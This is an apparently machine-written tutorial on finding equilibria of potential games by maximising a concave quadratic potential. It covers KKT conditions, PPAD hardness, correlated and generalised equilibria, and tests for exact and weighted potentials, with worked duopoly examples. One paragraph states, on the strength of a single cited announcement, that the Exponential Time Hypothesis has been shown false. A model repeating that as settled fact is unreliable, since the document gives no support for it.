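# Computing equilibria of potential games by convex quadratic programming

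## Potential games and the problem of computing an equilibrium

In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, describes every player's incentive to change strategy. Examples include drivers choosing routes through a congested road network and firms choosing how much to sell in a common market where the price falls linearly with total output. Economists, engineers and computer scientists want to find the equilibria of such games, the outcomes from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This is computationally hard for games in general, but much easier when the potential is concave and quadratic and linear inequalities describe the available strategies. The task is then a convex quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time.

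### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everybody chooses. Take two firms that sell the same good. Firm 1 makes x₁ units and firm 2 makes x₂, and each can make any quantity from 0 to 6, fractions included, so the strategy sets are continuous. The good sells at a price of 14 − x₁ − x₂. Each unit costs firm 1 two to make and costs firm 2 five. Subtracting costs from revenue gives the payoffs:

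u₁ = x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = x₂(9 − x₁ − x₂)

If firm 2's output x₂ is fixed, firm 1's profit is a parabola in x₁ that peaks at firm 1's best response, (12 − x₂)/2. Similarly, firm 2's best response is (9 − x₁)/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player from which no player gains by changing alone. Both best-response equations must therefore hold, and their only solution is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2. The price is then 7 and the profits are 25 and 4. The firms would earn more in total, 36 instead of 29, if firm 1 made 6 units and firm 2 made none. But that outcome is not an equilibrium, because firm 2 could then earn 2.25 by making 1.5 units.

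In larger games a strategy is a vector x_i, with one entry for each decision that player i makes. A quadratic game is one in which every payoff is a quadratic function of the strategies:

u_i = −½x_iᵀQ_ii x_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_iᵀQ_ij x_j + b_iᵀx_i

Player i's payoff may also contain terms that depend only on the other players' strategies, but these do not affect player i's best choice. The matrix Q_ij, called an interaction block, measures how player j's strategy changes the return on player i's own strategy. In the two-firm example, every block is a single number, with Q₁₁ = Q₂₂ = 2 and Q₁₂ = Q₂₁ = 1, and the linear coefficients are b₁ = 12 and b₂ = 9. The blocks form one large matrix Q, and the linear coefficients form one vector b.

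Games with finitely many options fit the same description if players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each option. These lists form a continuous set because their entries can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

### One function for all the players

An exact potential is a function Φ of everybody's strategies with the following property. Whenever a single player changes strategy and the others stay put, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's payoff. For the two firms,

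Φ = 12x₁ + 9x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂.

Suppose firm 2 makes 2 units and firm 1 increases its output from 3 units to 5. Firm 1's profit rises from 21 to 25, and Φ rises from 35 to 39. If firm 2 then increases its output from 2 units to 4 while firm 1 stays at 5, firm 2's profit falls from 4 to 0, and Φ falls from 39 to 35. Each time, Φ changes by the same amount as the profit of the firm that changed its output, although the two firms' profits differ.

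The potential tracks only what the player who moves gains or loses. It leaves out the effect on everyone else, so it does not measure the players' common good. When firm 1 moved from 3 units to 5, firm 2 lost exactly what firm 1 gained, so total profit stayed at 29 while Φ went up by 4.

Robert Rosenthal found the first general example of a potential game in 1973. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal defined a function that changes by exactly the delay a player saves or incurs by switching, and used it to prove that every congestion game has an equilibrium without randomisation. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games in general in 1996. They also proved, conversely, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

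It is often useful to loosen the definition slightly and use a weighted potential, which matches changes in the players' payoffs after each player's payoff is multiplied by a fixed positive weight. If firm 1 measured its payoff in dollars and firm 2 in cents, Φ would no longer be an exact potential, but it would be a weighted potential with weights of 1 for firm 1 and 1/100 for firm 2. Changing the units does not alter any player's best response.

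### Convexity and quadratic programmes

We can find an equilibrium by maximising the potential Φ, and how hard this is depends on the shapes of Φ and the strategy sets.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 6 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 6 is not, because it leaves out the points between them. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, and every polyhedron is convex. For example, the square of possible outputs for the two firms is a polyhedron defined by four inequalities.

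A function f is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment between any two of its points: f(tx + (1−t)y) ≥ tf(x) + (1−t)f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. A function is convex if its negative is concave, so −x² is concave and x² is convex. If a point in a convex set maximises a concave function among nearby points in the set, it also maximises the function over the whole set.

For a symmetric matrix Q, the quadratic function −½xᵀQx + bᵀx is concave exactly when Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x. For the two firms, xᵀQx = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂)², which is never negative. A matrix with only positive entries may still not be positive semidefinite. For example, if Q is the 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s off it, then x = (1, −1) gives xᵀQx = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2.

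A quadratic programme is the problem of maximising or minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints, for example maximising 4x − x² subject to x ≤ 1. A quadratic programme is convex when it maximises a concave function or, equivalently, minimises a convex one.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the rule "set the derivative to zero" to problems with constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that is never negative and that is zero unless the constraint holds with equality. At a solution, the multipliers must balance the slope of the function. In the small programme above, the slope 4 − 2x is zero only at x = 2, which the constraint rules out. The solution is x = 1, where the slope is 2 and the multiplier is therefore also 2. The multiplier gives the rate at which the maximum rises as the constraint is relaxed, so changing x ≤ 1 to x ≤ 1.01 raises the maximum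 by about 0.02.

In a convex quadratic programme, every point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a solution. In a maximisation problem whose objective is not concave, such a point may not be a solution. For example, if we maximise x² over the interval [−1, 2], the KKT conditions hold at −1, 0 and 2, but only 2 is a solution.

### What it means to compute an equilibrium

A claim that a computer can solve a problem must specify the input, the output and the allowed running time.

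The input consists of the game's coefficients, given as rational numbers, and its length L is the number of bits needed to write them down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on any input is at most some fixed polynomial in L, such as L³. Even a large coefficient adds little to L, since a million takes 20 bits and a billion takes 30. A method that tried every whole number up to the largest coefficient would therefore need a thousand times as many steps for ten more bits of input, and would not run in polynomial time.

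A stricter standard is strongly polynomial time. An algorithm meets it if the number of arithmetic operations is at most polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, regardless of the size of the coefficients, and if the intermediate numbers stay of polynomial size. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, is strongly polynomial when implemented carefully.

An algorithm may compute an equilibrium exactly or approximately. If firm 2's unit cost falls from 5 to 4, the equilibrium moves to x₁ = 14/3 and x₂ = 8/3. A program that returns 4.6667 and 2.6667 has only approximated it, but the error is negligible because each firm could gain only 0.0000000025 by adjusting its output. Such an approximation is called an ε-equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing alone.

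An ε-equilibrium can be far from any exact equilibrium even when ε is small. For example, a player whose payoff is −x²/1,000,000 loses only 0.01 by choosing x = 100 instead of the best choice, x = 0.

It is reasonable to ask for an exact solution to a convex quadratic programme. Once we know which constraints hold with equality, the KKT conditions become linear equations, and linear equations with rational coefficients have a rational solution whenever they have any. General games may not have a rational equilibrium. Nash's original paper contains a three-player game whose only equilibria are irrational. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) therefore ask for an approximate equilibrium, with the required accuracy given as part of the input.

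### Why general games are hard

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a ball or a cube to itself leaves some point fixed. The theorem guarantees that such a point exists but gives no quick way to find it. This matters to economists because they use equilibrium to predict behaviour, and, as Daskalakis and colleagues point out, if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market probably can't either.

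NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, does not suit the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium. Much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems comes from the possibility that no solution exists, but Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium does. Complexity theorists instead use the class PPAD, which covers problems where a particular path-following argument guarantees a solution.

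The defining problem of PPAD is called "end of the line". It concerns a directed graph whose points are all the strings of n bits. Each point has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, and two short programs compute its successor and predecessor. The string of all zeros has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one. The path that starts there has to stop somewhere, so the graph must contain at least one other endpoint, and the task is to find one. Following the path always works, but with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ points, and the path may visit a large share of them.

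Daskalakis and colleagues reduce the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium to an "end of the line" problem. They divide the set of all mixed strategies into tiny cells and use a rule, quick to compute at each step, that leads from one cell to the next. Wherever the walk stops, every point of the cell is an ε-equilibrium. Their main result is the reverse reduction. They build games whose players' equilibrium probabilities encode arithmetic, and use them to reduce any "end of the line" problem to finding an equilibrium among three players. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players, a case that researchers had expected to be easy.

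PPAD-completeness is evidence that computing an equilibrium is hard, but not a proof. A fast algorithm for equilibria would yield a fast algorithm for Brouwer fixed points, but every method that uses the Brouwer function only by evaluating it needs exponential time in the worst case. A proof that PPAD contains hard problems would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is easy to solve. That question was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

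Some lower bounds in this area relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The PPAD-completeness of computing equilibria does not depend on it.

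Computing an equilibrium can be hard even when payoffs are quadratic. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of several others and receives the sum of the payoffs. With mixed strategies, these payoffs have the form of a quadratic game in which every Q_ii is zero. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) shows that even approximate equilibria of polymatrix games with two actions per player are PPAD-hard to find, and determines how coarse the approximation must be before the problem becomes easy. Approximate here means that no player puts any probability on an action more than ε worse than the best one, which is slightly stricter than ε-equilibrium. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, adds a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD"; theorems of this type extend hardness to the case where a small fraction of the conditions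 may fail outright.

Equilibria are easy to compute only in games with additional structure. One such structure is the zero-sum property in two-player games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and linear programming finds the equilibria. Another is a concave quadratic potential.

### The procedure

Given a quadratic game in which linear inequalities limit each player's own strategy, the work goes in this order:

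1. Test for a potential. This comes down to comparing the interaction blocks for each pair of players; for the two firms, Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ are both 1.
2. Test for concavity, by checking that the full matrix Q is positive semidefinite.
3. Write the programme: maximise −½xᵀQx + bᵀx subject to all the players' constraints at once.
4. Solve it, with an algorithm that suits the accuracy required.
5. Check the answer. Hold the other players' strategies fixed, compute each player's best response, and see how much that player would gain by switching to it. At x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, neither firm gains anything.

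## Why maximising a concave potential finds the equilibria

Every maximiser of the potential is an equilibrium, which follows almost directly from the definition, so we can find an equilibrium by maximising the potential. There are no other equilibria if the potential is concave and differentiable and each player's strategy set is convex and does not depend on what the others choose.

### Every maximiser is an equilibrium

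Player i's strategy set is X_i, and X is the set of joint choices that take one strategy from each X_i. Suppose x* maximises Φ over X, and player i switches to another strategy in X_i while the others keep theirs. The new joint choice is still in X, so Φ is no higher there. Player i's payoff changes by the same amount as Φ, so player i does not gain. This holds for every player, so x* is an equilibrium.

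This argument needs neither concavity nor differentiability, and the strategy sets can even be finite, as in Rosenthal's congestion games. It also works for a weighted potential, because multiplying a payoff by a positive weight cannot turn a loss into a gain.

The argument assumes that Φ has a maximiser. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has one, but a concave quadratic function on an unbounded set may not. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) describes a game in which two players choose any real numbers x and y. Written as payoffs, their objectives are xy − x²/2 and xy + y − y²/2. The first player's best response is x = y and the second's is y = x + 1, so the game has no equilibrium. Yet it has a concave potential, y − (x − y)²/2, which grows without limit along the line x = y.

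### Under concavity, every equilibrium is a maximiser

Suppose every X_i is convex and Φ is concave and differentiable. Then a joint choice is an equilibrium if and only if it maximises Φ over X. Ui (2008) states this as a lemma in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* and credits it to Abraham Neyman. It remains to prove that every equilibrium maximises Φ. Let x* be an equilibrium and z any other point of X.

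1. Since X_i is convex, player i can move a small part of the way from x_i* towards z_i. No such move is profitable, so player i's payoff does not slope upwards in that direction: ∇_i u_i(x*)ᵀ(z_i − x_i*) ≤ 0. Here ∇_i u_i is the vector of derivatives of u_i with respect to player i's own strategy.
2. Since Φ is an exact potential, ∇_i u_i equals ∇_i Φ, so the same inequality holds for Φ.
3. Add up these inequalities for all the players. Since Φ is differentiable, its slope in a joint direction is the sum of its slopes in the players' separate directions, and so ∇Φ(x*)ᵀ(z − x*) ≤ 0.
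4. A concave function never rises above its tangent. Therefore Φ(z) ≤ Φ(x*) + ∇Φ(x*)ᵀ(z − x*) ≤ Φ(x*).

Since z was arbitrary, x* maximises Φ.

To illustrate these steps, suppose firm 1 in the two-firm example can make at most 4 units. Firm 1 then makes 4, firm 2 responds with (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5, and Φ is 38.25. At this point Φ has slope 1.5 in firm 1's output and 0 in firm 2's. For any other outputs z₁ and z₂, step 4 gives Φ(z) ≤ 38.25 + 1.5(z₁ − 4). The right-hand side is at most 38.25 because z₁ cannot exceed 4.

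Step 4 requires Φ to be concave in all the strategies together, not just each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own strategy. Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 1 and both receive xy. This payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in each player's own strategy. Neither player can gain by moving alone from (0, 0), so it is an equilibrium, but it does not maximise the potential xy, which is 0 there and 1 at (1, 1).

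Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, rewrites the players' separate optimality conditions as a statement that x* optimises the potential over all joint choices, without assuming the concavity this step needs. The game with payoff xy is a counterexample to the step. Wei's conclusion that every optimiser of the potential is an equilibrium is still correct, because a point that optimises the potential over all joint choices also optimises it over each player's own choices.

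Step 1 fails when the strategy sets are not convex. Suppose both players receive the concave payoff (x + y)/2 − (x − y)², but each must choose either 0 or 1. At (0, 0) they receive 0, and a player who switches alone to 1 receives −0.5. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium, although both would receive 1 at (1, 1). If players could also choose fractions between 0 and 1, either could gain by moving alone from 0 to 1/4, and (1, 1) would be the only equilibrium.

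### Payoffs with kinks

Step 3 fails when the potential has kinks. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and both receive min(x, y), the smaller number. This payoff function is concave and is also a potential for the game. At any point (t, t), a player who raises their number alone gains nothing, and a player who lowers it loses. Every point (t, t) is therefore an equilibrium, but only (1, 1) maximises the potential. The slope of min(x, y) at (t, t) is 0 if either number rises alone but 1 if both rise together, so the separate slopes do not add up to the joint one.

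An equilibrium may not maximise the potential even if the potential is strictly concave. If both players receive min(x, y) − (x² + y²)/10 instead, every point (t, t) is still an equilibrium and (1, 1) is still the only maximiser.

A kink doesn't cause this problem if it is in a term that involves only one player's strategy, because it then affects only that player's slope and the slopes still add up. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games in which each player's payoff combines a collective benefit with an individual reward. The individual reward can have a kink, for example because people feel losses more sharply than gains. If the collective benefit is differentiable, the equilibria and the maximisers of the potential still coincide.

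When the collective benefit itself has kinks, players who repeatedly switch to their best responses can get stuck at an equilibrium that does not maximise the potential. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues therefore add a small term that makes the potential strictly concave, and compute its unique maximiser, which is an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

A quadratic potential is differentiable everywhere, so none of this affects quadratic games.

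### The shape of the equilibrium set

If two points both maximise a concave function over a convex set, so does every point on the segment between them. Since the equilibria are exactly the maximisers of the concave potential, they form a convex set.

Suppose two neighbours contribute x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, to a shared garden. With s = x₁ + x₂, each neighbour's payoff is 2s − s²/2 minus their own contribution. The potential is s − s²/2, which is highest when s = 1, so every way of splitting a total contribution of 1 is an equilibrium. Because the potential is the same at all of them, maximising it can return any of them, regardless of how the payoffs are divided. If one neighbour contributes the whole amount, that neighbour gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

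In a quadratic game the equilibrium set is also a polyhedron. If x and z are both maximisers, Φ is constant on the segment between them, so (x − z)ᵀQ(x − z) = 0. Since Q is positive semidefinite, this implies Qx = Qz, and then bᵀx = bᵀz. So once we know one equilibrium x*, the equilibria are the points of X that satisfy the linear equations Qx = Qx* and bᵀx = bᵀx*.

If Φ is strictly concave, there is at most one equilibrium, because Φ would be higher at the midpoint between two maximisers than at either of them. For a quadratic potential, strict concavity means that xᵀQx is positive for every x other than zero. This holds for the two firms, so (5, 2) is their only equilibrium. A game can also have a unique equilibrium without strict concavity. The payoff (x + y)/2 − (x − y)² has only one maximiser on the unit square, even though it is linear along x = y.

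*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) applies these results to a game of exaggeration. Each player reports a point, the mechanism outputs a weighted average of the reports, and each player wants the output to be close to a private target. This game has a concave quadratic potential, so its equilibria are the potential's maximisers and form a convex set. The first-order conditions imply that if all the targets differ, at most one player reports a point in the interior of the allowed region, and the others exaggerate as far as the rules allow. If there is such an interior report, the output equals that player's target. Suppose two players with targets 0.2 and 0.4 report numbers between 0 and 1, and the output is the plain average. In equilibrium the first reports 0 and the second reports 0.8, so the output is 0.4.

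### Correlated equilibria

Players may also coordinate through a mediator. The mediator draws a joint choice at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their part of that choice. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendations. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. In the garden game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which neighbour pays for everything, and each neighbour would then have an expected payoff of 1.

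In general, a mediator can do more than this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers to drive on if the other swerves. A suitable mediator can get both to swerve some of the time, although both swerving is not an equilibrium.

A concave potential rules this out. Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that if the payoffs are bounded, the strategy sets are convex and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of maximisers of the potential. If the strategy sets are also compact (closed and bounded) and the potential is strictly concave, there is only one correlated equilibrium, which always recommends the unique maximiser. Liu had proved this in 1996 for firms that face linear demand, such as the two firms in the example.

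Ui's proof resembles the one above. Suppose a mediator sometimes recommends a joint choice that does not maximise Φ, and let x* be a maximiser. Whatever recommendation x_i player i receives, the player can deviate by moving a small part of the way from x_i towards x_i*. For a joint recommendation x, the players' rates of gain from these separate deviations add up to ∇Φ(x)ᵀ(x* − x). By concavity, this sum is at least Φ(x*) − Φ(x), which is zero if x maximises Φ and positive otherwise. The average of the sum over all the mediator's recommendations is therefore positive, so at least one player expects to gain by deviating and the distribution of recommendations is not a correlated equilibrium.

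The theorem also covers mixed equilibria, since a mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. So when the potential is a concave quadratic, players in a mixed equilibrium randomise only over points that maximise it.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they see their recommendations. This leaves them fewer ways to deviate than in a correlated equilibrium, so more distributions qualify. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) characterises the games that have only one coarse correlated equilibrium, and derives new conditions for a unique correlated or Nash equilibrium.

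### Uniqueness without a potential

A game can have a unique equilibrium without having a potential. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a condition for this, now called diagonal strict concavity. It requires positive weights r_i such that, for any two different joint choices x and z,

Σ r_i (∇_i u_i(x) − ∇_i u_i(z))ᵀ(x_i − z_i) < 0.

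If the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are smooth, a game that meets this condition has exactly one equilibrium. The uniqueness proof again adds up first-order conditions, and *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) uses the same argument. Suppose x and z were two equilibria. Then no player gains by moving from x towards z or from z towards x. Adding the corresponding inequalities, with the weights, shows that the sum above is at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

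In a quadratic game with equal weights, the condition says that Q + Qᵀ is positive definite, meaning that xᵀQx > 0 for every x other than zero. It places no restriction on how Q_ij compares with Q_ji. Suppose firm 2's output still lowers firm 1's return, but firm 1's output now raises firm 2's, perhaps because it advertises the product. The payoffs are

u₁ = x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = x₂(9 − x₂ + x₁).

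Now Q₁₂ = 1 and Q₂₁ = −1, and no positive weights can make these equal, so the game does not have a weighted potential. But xᵀQx = 2x₁² + 2x₂², so Rosen's condition holds and the only equilibrium is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 6. Ui proved that the same condition guarantees a unique correlated equilibrium, and that the weight r_i can vary with player i's own strategy. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition in another way.

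For a game that has an exact potential, Rosen's condition with equal weights holds if and only if the potential is strictly concave. The garden game has many equilibria, so it fails this condition, but maximising its potential still finds one of them. Rosen's condition also guarantees a unique equilibrium in some games that have no potential, but it does not provide a single function to maximise, so finding the equilibrium requires other methods.

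### When players share a constraint

The equivalence between equilibria and maximisers also assumes that each player's options do not depend on the others' choices. This assumption fails if players share a limited resource, such as a transmission line or a quota on total pollution. An outcome is then called a generalised equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a strategy that the others' current choices leave available.

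Gérard Debreu introduced this idea in 1952. Tatsuro Ichiishi later objected that such a model is not really a game, because the players cannot know their options until the others have chosen. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the model is useful anyway. For example, engineers who allocate power among telephone lines can compute a generalised equilibrium and impose it without anybody playing the game.

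Suppose two players take amounts x and y of a resource, with x, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1, and receive 2x and y. Each wants as much as possible, so every point with x + y = 1 is a generalised equilibrium. The potential 2x + y has only one maximiser, (1, 0). A maximiser over the shared set is still an equilibrium, but the converse fails at step 1 of the proof. At (1/2, 1/2), player 1 would like to increase x but cannot while player 2 keeps y = 1/2. The order of play can decide the outcome, as Wei points out for a similar game. If play starts at (0, 0), whoever moves first takes the whole resource.

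The KKT multipliers distinguish the maximiser. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (2019) describes them as prices that an administrator charges for the resource. At (1/2, 1/2), player 1 values a little more of the resource at 2 per unit and player 2 values it at 1, so there is no single price at which both would buy 1/2. At (1, 0), a price of 2 works because player 1 is willing to pay it and player 2 prefers to buy nothing.

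A variational equilibrium is a generalised equilibrium at which all players have the same multipliers on the shared constraints. Equivalently, it satisfies the summed inequality in step 3 for every z in the shared set. Step 4 then works as before, so when the potential Φ is concave and differentiable, the variational equilibria are exactly its maximisers over the shared set. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) shows that, even without concavity, every variational equilibrium of a potential game is a stationary point of the potential, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

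*Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (2026) calls the requirement of a common multiplier "a powerful equilibrium selection mechanism", but the equilibrium it selects depends on the units in which the players measure their payoffs. Facchinei and Kanzow give an example in which two players have costs (x₁ − 1)² and (x₂ − 1/2)² and share the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The variational equilibrium is (3/4, 1/4). Doubling player 2's cost leaves the set of generalised equilibria unchanged but moves the variational equilibrium to (2/3, 1/3). In the game with payoffs 2x and y, tripling player 2's payoff changes the potential to 2x + 3y and moves its maximiser from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

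Rosen's normalised equilibrium makes this choice explicit by assigning each player a positive weight. If the players pay a common price in the same currency, equal weights are natural. Otherwise, whoever writes the programme must choose the weights, and that choice determines which equilibrium the programme finds.

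## Testing a game for a concave potential

A modeller usually starts with the players' payoffs and has to test whether a potential exists and whether it is concave. In a quadratic game, both tests are short matrix calculations. For payoffs of higher degree, testing concavity can be intractable.

### The cross-derivative test

Suppose player 1 moves, player 2 moves, player 1 moves back, and player 2 moves back, tracing out a rectangle. If the game has an exact potential Φ, the four gains must add up to zero, because Φ returns to its starting value. In the two-firm example, firm 1 gains 4 by moving from 3 units to 5, and firm 2 then loses 4 by moving from 2 units to 4. Neither firm gains or loses by moving back, so the four gains add up to zero.

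The advertising example, with payoffs x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) for firm 1 and x₂(9 − x₂ + x₁) for firm 2, has no potential of any kind. Suppose each firm can make up to 10 units, and start from (2, 5). Firm 1 moves to 4 units, firm 2 moves to 7, firm 1 returns to 2 and firm 2 returns to 5. Each move raises the mover's payoff by 2, so a potential would have to rise four times in a row. This is impossible because the moves end where they started.

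On a small rectangle, the sum of the four gains is approximately the area multiplied by the difference between two mixed second derivatives. A potential therefore requires

∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²u_j/∂x_i∂x_j

for every pair of players and at every point. Monderer and Shapley proved that this condition is also sufficient when each strategy is a single number from an interval. Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, extend the result to vector strategies, for payoffs with continuous second derivatives and a convex set of joint choices. The condition must then hold for each entry of player i's strategy paired with each entry of player j's.

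In a finite game, which has no derivatives, one can check the rectangles directly. The game has an exact potential if and only if the four gains around every rectangle add up to zero.

### Building the potential

If a game passes the test, we can recover Φ by adding up the movers' gains along any path from a fixed starting point. The simplest path moves one player at a time. For the two firms, we start from (0, 0), where both profits are zero. If firm 1 moves first, it gains x₁(12 − x₁), and firm 2 then gains x₂(9 − x₁ − x₂). The total is the potential given earlier, and we get the same function if firm 2 moves first. Arefizadeh and colleagues show that this construction works for every game with an exact potential, even if the payoffs are not continuous.

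The construction also produces a function when the game has no potential, but that function depends on the order of the moves. In the advertising example, it contains the term +x₁x₂ if firm 1 moves first and −x₁x₂ if firm 2 moves first.

For smooth payoffs it is often easier to move all the players together along a straight line. Starting from zero, this gives

Φ(x) − Φ(0) = ∫₀¹ Σ x_iᵀ∇_i u_i(tx) dt.

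*Generalized potential games* (Duong, Dang-Ha and colleagues, 2019) states the formula for any smooth path and notes that the potential is unique up to an added constant.

### Quadratic games

In a quadratic game, the gradient of player i's payoff in the player's own strategy is b_i − Σ_j Q_ij x_j. (We can assume that Q_ii is symmetric, because replacing it by the average of itself and its transpose does not change the payoff.) The mixed second derivatives are the entries of −Q_ij. They are the same at every point, so one comparison for each pair of players is enough. An exact potential exists exactly when

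Q_ij = Q_jiᵀ for every pair i, j,

or in other words when the full matrix Q is symmetric. Along the straight line from zero, the integrand is bᵀx − t·xᵀQx, so

Φ = −½xᵀQx + bᵀx.

The transpose is easy to forget. Suppose two firms both sell coffee and tea, and each unit of firm 2's coffee lowers the return on firm 1's tea by 2. The game passes the test only if each unit of firm 1's tea also lowers the return on firm 2's coffee by 2. The effects between firm 1's coffee and firm 2's tea are a separate pair of entries, so they don't have to match this value.

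### Repair by weights

Some games fail the exact test only because the players measure their payoffs on different scales. Suppose firm i's price is a_i − β_i(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ + x₂ is total output and β₁ ≠ β₂. Then Q₁₂ = β₁ and Q₂₁ = β₂, so the game fails the exact test. If we divide firm i's payoff by β_i, both blocks become 1 and the game passes.

For example, let firm 2's price be 23 − 2(x₁ + x₂) and its unit cost 5, while firm 1's payoff stays the same. Firm 2's payoff is then x₂(18 − 2x₁ − 2x₂), which is twice its payoff in the original example. Giving firm 2's payoff a weight of 1/2 restores the original potential, and the equilibrium is again (5, 2).

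In general, a quadratic game has a weighted potential exactly when there are positive weights w_i with

w_i Q_ij = w_j Q_jiᵀ for every pair i, j.

The potential is −½xᵀWQx + (Wb)ᵀx, where W is the diagonal matrix that repeats w_i once for each entry of player i's strategy. Each player has only one weight, so weights can make WQ symmetric in fewer cases when strategies are vectors. For example, if Q₁₂ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and Q₂₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, no weights work, because the first entries require w₁ = w₂ and the second require w₁ = 2w₂.

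With three players and scalar strategies, the weights must satisfy w₁Q₁₂ = w₂Q₂₁, w₂Q₂₃ = w₃Q₃₂ and w₃Q₃₁ = w₁Q₁₃. If we multiply these equations together, the weights cancel and leave the cycle condition

Q₁₂Q₂₃Q₃₁ = Q₂₁Q₃₂Q₁₃.

Three firms whose prices fall at rates 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 6. If Q₃₂ rises from 3 to 4, the right-hand side becomes 8 and no weights exist.

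The weights must also be positive, which requires Q_ij and Q_ji to have the same sign or both be zero. The cycle condition does not guarantee this. Suppose Q₂₁ and Q₃₂ are −1 and the other four interactions are 1. Both sides of the cycle condition are then 1, but the first equation requires w₁ = −w₂. Duong and colleagues omit the sign requirement when they characterise potential games by cycle conditions, although their definition of a potential game requires positive weights. If a player's weight were negative, the function would decrease when that player's payoff increased, so maximising the function could give that player the worst available strategy.

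With many players, there are too many cycles to check one by one. A quicker test gives one player a weight of 1 and works outwards, setting w_j = w_i Q_ij/Q_ji for each player j who interacts with a player i whose weight is already known. Once every player has a weight, the test checks whether the same equation holds for the unused pairs. If the players fall into groups that do not interact with each other, each group needs its own starting player.

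The cycle condition is an equation, so coefficients estimated from data will rarely satisfy it exactly. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives the example of three firms that sell different products and compete on price. The effects of each firm's price on the others' sales must satisfy the same kind of equation, but typical values do not.

A generalised ordinal potential is looser than a weighted one, because it only has to rise, by any amount, whenever a player makes a profitable move. But Ewerhart shows that a game with scalar strategies, quadratic costs and non-zero interactions has a generalised ordinal potential only if it has a weighted one, at least when some equilibrium lies in the interior of the strategy sets. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) similarly shows that, for games on networks, a quadratic function that only has to reproduce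 the players' best responses exists if and only if the network can be rescaled into a symmetric matrix.

Even when weights cannot remove the asymmetry, they can reduce it. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles whose objectives place different importance on keeping clear of one another. It uses bisection to find the weights that minimise the asymmetry, solving a set of linear inequalities at each step. Optimising the resulting function gives an ε-equilibrium, where ε depends on the remaining asymmetry.

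### Testing for concavity

Once we have a symmetric matrix, we still have to check that it is positive semidefinite. If the game needed weights, we test WQ, because testing the symmetric part of Q can reject a game that should pass. For example, let Q have 3s on the diagonal, with Q₁₂ = 8 and Q₂₁ = 1. At x = (1, −1), xᵀQx = −3, so Q fails the test. But with weights 1 and 8, WQ has rows (3, 8) and (8, 24) and is positive definite.

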